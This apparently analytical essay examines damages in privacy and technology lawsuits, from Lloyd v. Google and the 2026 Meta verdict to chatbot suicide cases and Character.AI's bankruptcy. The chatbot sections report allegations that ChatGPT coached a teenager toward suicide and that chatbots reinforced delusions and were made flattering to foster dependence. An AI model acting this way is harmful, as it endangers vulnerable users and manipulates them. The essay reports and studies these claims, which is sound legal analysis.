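English courts came close to allowing Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, to bring a single claim against Google on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users whose browsing it had secretly tracked in 2011 and 2012. He proposed the same sum for everyone, for loss of control over their data. At £750 each, the total would have been about £3 billion.

In Lloyd v. Google (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously stopped the claim. Under the data protection law in force at the time of the tracking, a claimant had to prove financial loss or distress, and losing control of data was neither. The court also held that damages would depend on what Google had done with each person's data. Lloyd had tried to avoid this by claiming only the minimum harm that every user had suffered. But that minimum had to apply even to a user about whom Google had learned almost nothing,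 and the court thought such a user would be entitled to no damages.

The judges said that Lloyd could have asked the court to decide only whether Google had broken the law, leaving each user to claim damages afterwards. That would have been of little practical use, because a company that funds lawsuits has no reason to pay for a first stage that produces no money, and few people would start a second stage for a few hundred pounds.

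Smaller groups have had more success. In Farley v. Paymaster (2025), hundreds of police officers sued together after a pension administrator sent their benefit statements to out-of-date addresses. The High Court struck out most of the claims because the officers could not show that anyone had opened the envelopes. The Court of Appeal restored them, holding, like the European court, that there is no minimum level of seriousness and that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough. Each officer still had to prove that their fear was reasonable.

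Each officer could at least identify the letter that had gone astray. A rule that makes it easier to claim for slight harm would not help someone like Maria, who may never learn that she was wronged.

### Choosing the fixed sum

Suppose a company secretly keeps voice recordings of a million users. Of these, 900,000 hardly mind, and the harm to each is worth $5. The other 100,000 are upset, and the harm to each is worth $155. The total harm is $20 million, or $20 per user on average.

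| Rule | People paid | Company pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 each through a class action | 1,000,000 | $1 billion |
| $100 each for the 1 percent who claim | 10,000 | $1 million |
| Proof of individual loss, with 1 percent of the upset users suing | 1,000 | $155,000 |
| $20 each through a class action | 1,000,000 | $20 million |

Requiring people to prove their individual losses gives the most accurate awards. Each person who sues receives exactly $155, but the company pays for less than 1 percent of the total harm. If everyone receives $1,000 instead, the company pays fifty times the total harm.

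A payment of $20 is wrong for every user. It gives most of them $15 too much and the rest $135 too little. It still gives the company the right incentive, because the errors cancel in the total. The errors also matter little for insurance, since few people would buy cover against $155 of annoyance. For someone like Daniel, who was seriously ill, an average payment would be a poor substitute for an individual award. The Illinois law deals with this by letting victims claim their actual loss if it is larger than the fixed sum.

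In practice, a legislature would struggle to know that the average is $20, because it has to choose a number before most of the harm happens. It also has to remember to update the number. Illinois has kept its figure at $1,000 since 2008, so inflation has removed roughly a third of its value. Even so, it is hard to believe that an average worker would have paid close to $1,000 to avoid a fingerprint scan at work.

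Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning could justify $1,000 in damages for a $20 harm if the company had to pay for only one violation in fifty. That is hard to argue for employers, whose workers know they are scanning their fingers every day. The argument is stronger for Clearview, because most people can't tell that it has copied their photographs, but Clearview could not have paid $1,000 each to even 250,000 people.

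## The 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to mental health

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in K.G.M. v. Meta awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, to a young woman who claimed that Instagram and YouTube had damaged her mental health. It was the first verdict in thousands of American lawsuits that accuse social media companies of addicting young users. She had to prove that the platforms had harmed her, and the jury had to decide what the harm was worth, whereas workers who sued under the Illinois biometric law could collect a fixed sum without proving that a fingerprint scan had harmed them.

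Kaley, whom court papers call K.G.M., was 20 at the time. She testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and sometimes spent 16 hours a day on the apps (Luciano-Adams, *Jury Finds Meta, Google Liable in Social Media Addiction Trial*, 2026). She developed anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance that others barely notice. At school she would run to the bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). She also sued the owners of TikTok and Snapchat, which settled before the trial for undisclosed sums.

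### Why she sued over design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. If Kaley had blamed the posts that made her feel ugly, her case would probably never have reached a jury. Her lawyers instead blamed features the companies had built, including infinite scroll, autoplaying videos, constant notifications and filters that alter faces in photographs. They argued that these features made the apps addictive, and that the companies knew this and failed to warn young users.

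Carolyn Kuhl, the judge overseeing the California cases, accepted the distinction. *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) quotes her ruling that a company can't be liable in negligence for allowing certain content on its platform, but can be liable if it designed or operated the platform negligently and this was a substantial factor in the injury. In November 2025 she refused to end Kaley's case before trial. She reasoned that infinite scroll might have led a user to harmful posts, but that this possibility did not rule out liability for harm from the scrolling itself.

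Courthouse News' *Landmark social media addiction trial heads to jury* explains that Kuhl treated the online bullying Kaley had suffered as other people's content, for which the companies were not liable, but counted likes, filters and recommendation algorithms as design. The jurors had to disregard the posts and videos Kaley had seen.

Critics think the line between design and content is artificial. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that nobody would be addicted to an Instagram that showed only videos of paint drying, even with the same infinite scroll and notifications, so the harm must come from the content. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, says in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* that if claimants can get around Section 230 by suing over design,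 they will always do so. The same article gives the opposing view that Section 230 exists to spare platforms the overwhelming work of policing every post, and that a claim about one engagement feature doesn't impose that work.

The paint example shows that the features are harmless without interesting content, but they could still add to the harm when the content is interesting. Testing this would mean keeping the posts the same and removing the feature, for example by giving a twelve-year-old the same Instagram without notifications at night. The objection does not refute the design theory, but the test is demanding, and nobody could run it on Kaley's childhood.

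### What made her ill

Before the trial, the companies tried to exclude the experts who would testify on general causation, meaning whether social media can cause mental illness at all. Judge Kuhl found that many of the studies these experts relied on were based on correlations. Correlation is weak evidence here because unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. She still let ten of the experts testify, which left the jury to decide how much weight to give the studies.

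Most of the argument at the trial was about Kaley herself. The defence said that her mother had abused her verbally and physically and that her father had left when she was 3. Her sister had attempted suicide and been in hospital with an eating disorder before Kaley's own trouble with body image began. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that the companies argued that social media had played only a small part in her treatment and that no one had diagnosed her with an addiction. A psychiatrist who testified did not recall social media as the common factor in her main problems.

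Kaley defended her mother and said some of her posts about her mother were exaggerated. Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, pointed to an emergency room record in which Kaley reported suicidal thoughts after her mother took her phone away. He argued that social media had become a harmful way of coping with her other troubles, as cigarettes can be.

Paul Schmidt, a lawyer for Meta, asked the jury whether anything would have been different without Instagram. That is hard to answer for any child with such a difficult home life, and Daniel would face the same question, since he suspected his neighbours before he opened the chatbot. But the jury had an easier question to decide, because Kaley only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, not that the apps were the only or main cause of her illness.

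YouTube's lawyer, Luis Li, also argued that Kaley's use of the platform had peaked when she was 8, before many of the disputed features existed. The company's data showed that she had watched YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for about a minute a day on average. Lanier replied that YouTube had been her gateway to the other platforms.

### What the jury decided

The jurors answered the same seven questions about each company. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta sets out two routes to liability:

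- Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and this was a substantial factor in harming Kaley.
- Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise it. It failed to give an adequate warning, though a reasonable company would have given one, and that failure was a substantial factor in harming her.

A finding against the companies on either design or warnings was enough for liability. The jury answered yes to every question for both companies, so a successful appeal on design alone might not remove the finding about warnings.

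Ten of the twelve jurors agreed on liability, and nine, the minimum California requires, agreed on the damages and how to split them.

| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of responsibility | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Compensatory damages | $2.1 million | $900,000 | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $900,000 | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

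The *Verdict Form* had a single blank for all compensatory damages, with no separate lines for therapy, lost earnings and suffering, and no space for reasons. EPIC, a privacy group, called the $3 million compensation for pain and suffering, but the jury did not specify what it was for.

The percentages also show only how the jury divided blame between Meta and YouTube. The two companies were the only names on the list and their shares had to add up to 100, so the jury could not use the list to assign part of the blame to TikTok, Snapchat or Kaley's mother. The same completed form could mean that the jurors valued all her suffering at $10 million and thought the two companies had caused 30 percent of it, or that they valued it at $3 million and blamed the companies for all of it.

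### Where the $3 million came from

Lanier did not ask the jury for a specific amount of compensation. He explained why to Casady (2026) in *Lanier Talks Jury Selection, Outcome, What's Next After Win Against Meta, Google*. The jury had heard that Kaley's mother encouraged her to sue for the money, and he did not want to look like a greedy lawyer. He had also chosen jurors who seemed likely to find the companies liable rather than jurors who seemed likely to award a lot, and he told his team that they might win only $250,000.

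The lawyer had not suggested a figure, so the jurors worked out their own. Two of them told reporters that they had considered what an average person might earn, what Kaley had been through and what kind of job she could now hold. Daily Journal took this to explain the full $6 million. Luciano-Adams quotes one juror as applying it to the $3 million in compensation. That is more plausible, because the jury settled that sum before it heard any argument about the amount of punitive damages.

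$3 million spread over a 45-year working life is about $67,000 a year, a believable salary. But it is unclear whether the jurors were replacing earnings that Kaley had lost or using a lifetime's pay as a rough measure of a damaged life. If they were replacing lost earnings and she can still earn $30,000 a year, those losses would be about $1.65 million, ignoring interest, leaving $1.35 million for suffering and treatment. If they used the salary only as a rough measure, the whole $3 million could be for suffering.

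The difference would matter in a state that capped non-economic damages at $250,000. If the $1.35 million were all for suffering, Kaley would keep $1.9 million on the first reading and $250,000 on the second. The difference also makes the award hard to compare with English ones. The general psychiatric scale in England tops out at about £154,000, but a judge would add lost earnings separately.

In arguing for punitive damages, Lanier showed the jury a jar of sweets, each standing for a billion dollars of the companies' worth. Kuhl told the jurors to treat Meta as worth $217 billion and Google's parent company as worth $415 billion. After about 40 minutes, they chose $2.1 million for Meta and $900,000 for YouTube. For a person worth $100,000, the equivalent payments would be about 97 cents and 22 cents. The jurors followed the 70/30 split, though they did not have to, so the richer company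 owed less.

One juror said afterwards, "We wanted them to feel it." Yet Manila Bulletin's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that some jurors had argued for more and that the jury held back because it was uneasy about giving one young woman a larger lump sum. The goals of deterrence and compensation conflicted here. The jurors may have wanted the companies to pay more than they wanted Kaley to receive, but they had no way to order that.

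Deterrence depends on the total Meta expects to pay to everyone its design harms, so the award isn't necessarily a poor deterrent just because it is small relative to Meta's wealth. Under Polinsky and Shavell's theory, doubling the compensation, as this jury did, would be right if half of those people won damages. If only one in a hundred did, Meta would still pay for only 2 percent of the harm.

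### The appeals and the trials that never happened

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and on 9 June she refused. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley regardless of the content she saw. Kuhl also upheld the punitive damages, according to Social Media Victims Law Center (2026), whose lawyers represent Kaley. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, as Huamani (2026) reports in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*. Meta's appeal was still pending in early November.

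Kaley's case was a bellwether trial, a test trial whose result is meant to guide the settlement of many similar claims. About 3,000 other people have claims in the same California proceeding, and thousands more cases are in federal court. Goldman says in Bansal (2026), *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, that such trials show whether the claims are likely to succeed and how much each is worth. Kuhl had chosen 20 cases at random for this purpose.

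The next trial was due to start on 27 July. YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled with the plaintiff, a teenager from Florida, who then dropped the case against Meta. Kuhl planned to try two claims together in the autumn, one by an 18-year-old from Mississippi and the other by a 16-year-old from Illinois. TikTok and YouTube settled first, followed by Meta during jury selection at the end of October. Snap's settlement on 2 November ended the trial, which Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* counts as the second Los Angeles bellwether. The terms are confidential.

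Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks the companies are settling even cases they might win, because causation is a subtle argument to put to a jury that already dislikes them. If he is right, a settlement shows that the company fears a very large verdict, but it doesn't show how large or how likely the company thinks that verdict would be. The companies know what they paid, but an outside insurer or a family with a new claim does not.

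### Penalties paid to states

The day before Kaley's verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state's attorney general had sued after an undercover investigation into the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) notes that the jury imposed the maximum of $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations.

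| | Kaley's damages | New Mexico's penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who collects | The injured person | The state |
| What the claimant must prove | Negligence that harmed her | Violations of consumer law |
| What sets the total | Her loss, plus punishment | Number of violations × up to $5,000 |
| Total | $6 million | $375 million |

New Mexico did not have to prove that any particular teenager was ill, or how ill. It estimated that Meta had 208,700 teenage users in the state, so the penalty comes to about $1,800 per teenage user. Private lawsuits would have cost Meta the same amount if 125 teenagers had each won $3 million. A state can therefore penalize a company for harm that victims never sue over. But the penalties don't measure what an illness is worth, because $5,000 is the most that the law allowed.

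The total also depends heavily on how violations are counted. New Mexico asked for about $2 billion, based on roughly two violations per teenager, but the jury's count resulted in less than a fifth of that amount.

In August, 29 states were about to try their own case against Meta in federal court in Oakland, under laws with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Meta calculated that it could owe $1.4 trillion, close to the value of the company. A lawyer for California put the figure nearer to $193 billion and suggested that Meta had picked the highest theoretical number for shock value, as Mekelburg (2026) reports in *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins*. At the maximum penalty, Meta's total would require 70 million violations and California's fewer than 10 million.

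Later that month, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion in a settlement with 52 attorneys general. That is at most 9 percent of California's figure and a little over 1 percent of Meta's. The settlement is far larger than White Castle's relative to the worst case, but in both cases the legal maximum was a poor forecast of the payment. States have continued to sue technology companies since the settlement. In October, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, making many claims similar to those against Meta, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

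### What one verdict reveals about thousands of claims

The amount the companies could owe the other 3,000 claimants in the California proceeding varies widely with the assumptions used. If each claimant received what Kaley did, the total would be $18 billion.

| Share of claimants who would win | Average award to a winner | Value of 3,000 claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | $6 million | $18 billion |
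| Half | $1 million | $1.5 billion |
| One in five | $250,000 | $150 million |

Kaley's win makes the last row less likely, but it is much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that before the verdict, an insurer thought claimants would win either 90 percent or 30 percent of trials, with equal probability. One win is three times as likely if the rate is 90 percent, so the insurer should now put the probability of that rate at 75 percent, which leaves a 25 percent chance that most claimants would lose.

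The size of the award is even harder to generalise from. American awards for similar injuries vary widely, and with data this skewed, a reliable average requires many verdicts. Suppose the standard deviation of awards, counting a loss as zero, is twice their average. An estimate from a single trial then has a standard error of 200 percent of the true average. If all 20 randomly chosen cases went to a verdict, the standard error would still be about 45 percent. The cases that reach a verdict are also no longer a random sample, because the companies decide which ones to settle.

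Kaley's trial is a better guide to how other juries will decide negligence than to how they will decide causation and damages. The internal documents and Mark Zuckerberg's testimony, which two jurors said did not sit well with them, concern Meta's conduct towards all its young users. Other juries will probably hear similar evidence, so they may well find negligence too. Causation and loss depend more on each claimant's years of use, medical records and family. A claimant who joined Instagram at 15 and whose therapist mentioned it in her notes would have a different case on both.

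Lanier thinks the $6 million award will help the parties settle because it is large enough to worry the companies but not large enough to give the remaining claimants unrealistic hopes. He says his verdicts of hundreds of millions of dollars or more in other bellwether trials did raise such hopes, and that defendants would not pay those sums to everybody. He has about 150 clients in the California proceeding, so he has an interest in saying this, but the point is reasonable, because a verdict can give negotiators a number to argue from even if it isn't an accurate estimate of anything.

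All these claims share the risk that appeal courts will decide Section 230 protects the design of a feed as well as the posts in it, which could make most of the claims nearly worthless at once. If there is a 40 percent chance of that, a claim otherwise worth $500,000 has an expected value of about $300,000, but after the appeal it will be worth either $500,000 or close to nothing. An insurer that covered several platforms would therefore face correlated losses. Meta may have to bear the cost alone, since a court has ruled that its insurers do not owe it a defence.

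## Lawsuits over suicide and delusion linked to chatbots

The jurors in Kaley's case had to disregard the posts and videos she had seen, because other people had made them. Chatbot companies have a weaker claim to the same protection, since their own models write the replies. Families have sued over those replies since 2024, at first mostly after a teenager's suicide and later also after delusions. No such case appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026, so no jury has yet set damages for this kind of harm.

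### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, formed what Henson describes as a romantic, addictive relationship with one of them, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company designed its characters to pass for people, exposed children to obscene conversations and concealed its safety disclaimers.

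The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before it heard any evidence, but in May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of it go ahead. American courts had often held that words and ideas are not products, a rule that would have ended Garcia's product liability claims. Conway ruled that Garcia could sue over defects in the app, such as the lack of a proper age check, but not over the ideas a character expressed. This distinction resembles the one between design and content in Kaley's case and is open to the same objection, because an age check only matters if the conversations it restricts are dangerous.

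The defendants also relied on the First Amendment. According to Legal Newsline, Conway replied that they had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared" to hold that they are. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", the Free Speech Center reports. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a right to receive speech would cover the chatbot's output only if that output is speech.

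Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that Conway limited her ruling on speech to "this stage" of the case, and thinks she was uncomfortable with a new legal question. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. They are right that the question is still open. If an appeals court decided that a chatbot's replies deserve the same protection as a novel, most of the claims described here would become much weaker.

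Garcia lost one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Futurism notes that such a claim is hard to prove when the person who suffered the distress has died.

No appeals court reviewed the ruling. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* says the cases covered various injuries to young users, including two suicides. According to Levine (2026), in *Character.AI & Google Move to Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, the terms are confidential and the companies admitted no wrongdoing. Insurers therefore know from the ruling that a family can get past the first stage of a lawsuit, but they have no settlement figure from which to estimate how much a family could collect.

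### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm while the chatbot kept the conversation going.

OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also argued that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

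The chatbot's 100 referrals to help are good evidence that it did not simply encourage him. But each one also shows that the system had detected the danger, so OpenAI will find it hard to say that it could not have foreseen the harm. A jury will probably want to know what happened after each referral. If the chatbot returned to the same subject two messages later, his parents can argue that a careful company would have ended the conversation or alerted an adult. They would still need evidence that this would have saved him.

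The Raines also have to prove that OpenAI owed their son a duty. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. OpenAI could argue that it owes ChatGPT's users no more than a pastor owes the people he counsels. That comparison works only if the claim is that ChatGPT failed to rescue Adam, but his parents allege something more serious, that it made him worse.

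Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, which breaks the causal link between a defendant's negligence and the death. In Tate v. Canonica (1960), a California appeal court set out exceptions, including that a defendant who intended to cause serious distress can be liable for a suicide that results. A defendant who was only negligent can be liable if the victim could no longer control the impulse, but not if the victim understood the act and could have stopped.

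Under this rule, a more severe illness makes it easier for a family to show that the victim had lost control, but also easier for the company to argue that the illness killed him.

### What each injury is worth in California

California's courts are likely to produce many of the first damages figures. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, which brings such cases with other lawyers, filed four suits against OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026, after a dozen earlier ones in the state. Many of these suits are now part of a single coordinated proceeding.

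What a claimant can recover depends on the injury and on who is suing.

| Injury | Who claims | Main damages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | Close family | Lost financial support, funeral costs, lost love and companionship |
| Death | The victim's estate | Treatment costs and lost pay before death, suffering before death, punitive damages |
| Attempted suicide | The survivor | Treatment costs, lost pay, past and future suffering, punitive damages |
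| Psychosis or delusion | The patient | The same as for attempted suicide |
| Distress without a diagnosis | The user | Emotional distress, if it is serious and the company had a duty to prevent it |

When a child dies, most of the award to the parents is for lost companionship, because few parents depend on a teenager's income. Under California's jury instructions, jurors must exclude the parents' grief from the award. Under Thing v. La Chusa (1989), parents can claim separately for the shock of the death only if they were there and understood what was happening, so a mother who learns of the death an hour later cannot claim for that shock.

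For a long time, California also gave the estate nothing for the victim's own suffering before death, so a defendant could save money if the victim died before the case ended. A law that took effect in 2022 suspended this rule for suits filed over the next four years, and the legislature has since extended the suspension to suits filed before 2030. The change could matter a great deal in chatbot cases, because the family can claim for months of worsening despair, much of it documented in the dated chat history. After a fatal car crash, by comparison, the suffering before death may last minutes.

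A child who survives can claim for a lifetime of suffering and care, and the total may well be higher than after a death. But the parents lose their claim for companionship, because in Baxter v. Superior Court (1977) the California Supreme Court refused to allow that claim when a child is injured. A husband or wife can bring such a claim when their spouse is injured.

Daniel's claim belongs in the fourth row. His main difficulty is still the duty of care, since he has no physical injury. California lets people recover for purely emotional harm, but those who sue for negligence must show a duty that the defendant assumed or that arises from their relationship with the defendant. A company that advertises its chatbot as a companion has arguably assumed such a duty, though the argument is weaker for a company that sells a tool for writing emails.

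A user who was frightened or miserable for a month without becoming ill will usually get no compensation. To win, the user must show distress so serious that an ordinary, reasonable person could not cope with it, and even then few lawyers would take the case. This is probably the most common harm in the table and the one companies are least likely to pay for.

### Proving that the chatbot made the difference

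Suppose 100 people a year in a large group of users would develop psychosis without a chatbot, and 120 do with it. The chatbot caused 20 of the illnesses, but each patient has only a 1 in 6 chance of being one of those 20. A claimant in a civil case has to show that the product more likely than not caused the illness, so on these numbers alone all 120 would lose.

If the chatbot tripled the number of cases to 300, each patient would have a 2 in 3 chance, and all 300 could win. With damages of $300,000 per illness, the company would pay the following sums:

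| Cases without the chatbot | Cases with it | Harm caused | Damages paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 120 | $6 million | $0 |
| 100 | 300 | $60 million | $90 million |

A court could get both totals right by awarding each patient damages in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. In the first case, each patient would receive $50,000, for a total of $6 million. American courts seldom do this, partly because it compensates many people whom the defendant did not hurt.

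In practice a claimant will have more than statistics. Daniel's chat history has the date of every message, and a psychiatrist could follow his illness through it, from a vague suspicion in the first week to a complete secret code in the eighth. The jury in Kaley's case had only usage figures and her memories of childhood. But Daniel's history can't show what he would have done without the chatbot. He might have recovered, or he might have found the same encouragement on an internet forum.

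Some families don't have the full chat history. Claims Journal's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026) describes a suit by parents in North Carolina whose 13-year-old daughter discussed suicidal thoughts with Google's AI for months on a school laptop and began to harm herself. Her parents say that Google does not provide search histories for student accounts, so they cannot see most of the replies she received. Claimants in that position have to win a dispute over documents before they can properly argue causation.

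Emma's parents also say that her use rose sharply in December 2025, and they link the rise to Google's release of a new model, Gemini 3 Flash. They cite KORA, a nonprofit research project, which found that this model responded appropriately to messages about mental health only 7 percent of the time, much less often than its predecessor. One girl's history is weak evidence that the update was responsible, because she was also confiding more in the chatbot that month. But if thousands of users got worse in the weeks after the same update, and users of an unchanged product did not, the update would be a much more convincing explanation.

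### What OpenAI's figures count

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its users have conversations in a given week that contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) puts this at about 1.2 million of 800 million users. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people.

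These figures are for people who seemed to be at risk when they used ChatGPT, not people it harmed. Many were ill before they used it, as OpenAI says Adam Raine was, and some may have found it helpful. The figures also depend on software recognising a rare condition from a few lines of text, so a small error rate could change them considerably. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 does not give an annual total, because many of the same people will appear week after week.

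The size of the user base explains much of the first figure. About 9 in every 100,000 people in the world die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died at that rate, 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect. If the chatbot raised or lowered that risk by 1 percent, it would cause or prevent 720 deaths a year, but OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million would be much the same in either case.

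An insurer setting a premium has the same problem. If ChatGPT caused the illness in 1 percent of the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, the 5,600 cases would total $1.68 billion at $300,000 each. If it caused 1 in 10,000, the total would be $16.8 million. The published figures give no basis for choosing between these two totals.

### Whether chatbots make symptoms worse

The best evidence that a chatbot can help comes from a randomised trial that Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published in 2025. They gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and put 104 others on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen considerably more in the group with the chatbot. But the researchers had trained Therabot for this work and monitored its conversations, so the trial is weak evidence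 about general chatbots used without monitoring, and even weaker evidence about delusions.

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people in 2025. They randomly assigned participants to different voices and topics, but everyone used the chatbot and chose how much to use it. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed nearly 21,000 American adults and reported in January 2026 that people who used generative AI every day had about 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. Both findings are consistent with harm, but also with lonely and depressed people talking to chatbots more.

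These studies are far too small to measure any effect on psychosis or suicide, which are rare. Around 25 in 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year. If a chatbot raised that to 30, a trial with the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the increase would need about 1.7 million people in each group for a year. Only the companies have that many users. They could look for an effect by delaying a new model for half of their users by a few months and comparing signs of crisis in the two groups, but their lawyers might advise against it because the results could be used against them in court.

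Courts currently have good evidence that a carefully supervised chatbot can relieve depression, and weak evidence that heavy use of an ordinary one is associated with feeling worse. The evidence on delusions is mostly individual case histories. Daniel's lawyer will have to rely on the chat history and a psychiatrist's testimony, and the company's expert will point out that no study supports them.

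### The states' suits against OpenAI

State governments can avoid much of this difficulty because they can win penalties without proving that any particular person became ill, as in New Mexico's case against Meta. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely mainly on consumer protection law and say the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety. Jones (2026), in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Harms Children*, reports that they also accuse it of creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works.

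The states say that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and has coached users to harm themselves or others. According to Bernard and Hendrix, their broader complaint is that OpenAI made its models flattering and humanlike so that users would depend on them. Someone like Daniel would still have to file his own lawsuit to collect anything.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public and can afford to fight lawsuits for years. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its bankruptcy is the first real test of what families can collect from a chatbot company with few assets.

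Character.AI's chief executive blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The operational problems were probably the largest, and they would have put the company in serious trouble even if nobody had sued it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that the technology news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. Revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, while the company spent $10 million a month on computing alone in 2025. By August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

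Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts Character.AI's debts at more than $50 million. The company is selling its assets to pay them. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said that Smirks and Pangs had won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain of the company's legal claims. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that the cash part of the winning bid is $24.7 million. That equals about three months of the company's recent losses. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

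The families are in a poor position to be paid. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are generally paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and certain debts such as recent wages and taxes. People with injury claims normally share what remains with the other unsecured creditors, in proportion to what each is owed. The early court papers that Bot Mutiny read did not explain how the company would treat the lawsuits, and in mid-October the unsecured creditors still had no official committee to represent them.

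Suppose, using invented numbers, that both sales go through and bring in $44.7 million in cash, of which $14.7 million goes to the creditors who are paid first. The remaining $30 million has to cover $50 million of ordinary debts and 100 families with claims of $3 million each. These creditors would receive about 8.6 cents on the dollar, so each family would get about $257,000. Any liability insurance the company bought could increase that amount. A family that collected a settlement early in the year is much better off than one that sued in August.

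In this example, the families' claims would no longer cost the shareholders anything, because the ordinary debts alone exceed the $30 million available and the shareholders have already lost everything. The $26 million that goes to the families comes out of what landlords, suppliers and other creditors would have received. The threat of a larger award would therefore give the owners no further reason to make the product safer, which is the judgment-proof problem.

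The buyer will probably not pay for past harm either. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company is asking to sell its assets free and clear of all claims, to the fullest extent bankruptcy law allows. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November, when the price was still $10 million, required a court order freeing the buyer from liability for users' interactions with the app before the sale.

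Selling assets this way raises more for every creditor, because a buyer who might owe millions to unknown families would bid much less, or not at all. But it also lets the same models stay in use under an owner who owes nothing for what they did before the sale.

State attorneys general have intervened in the sale, mainly over privacy. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows whether the company had any right to the data it used to build them. The company says that no accounts or data of users under 18 will go to the buyer. That protects the children's privacy, but their chats are also the families' best evidence, so someone has to preserve them until the lawsuits end.

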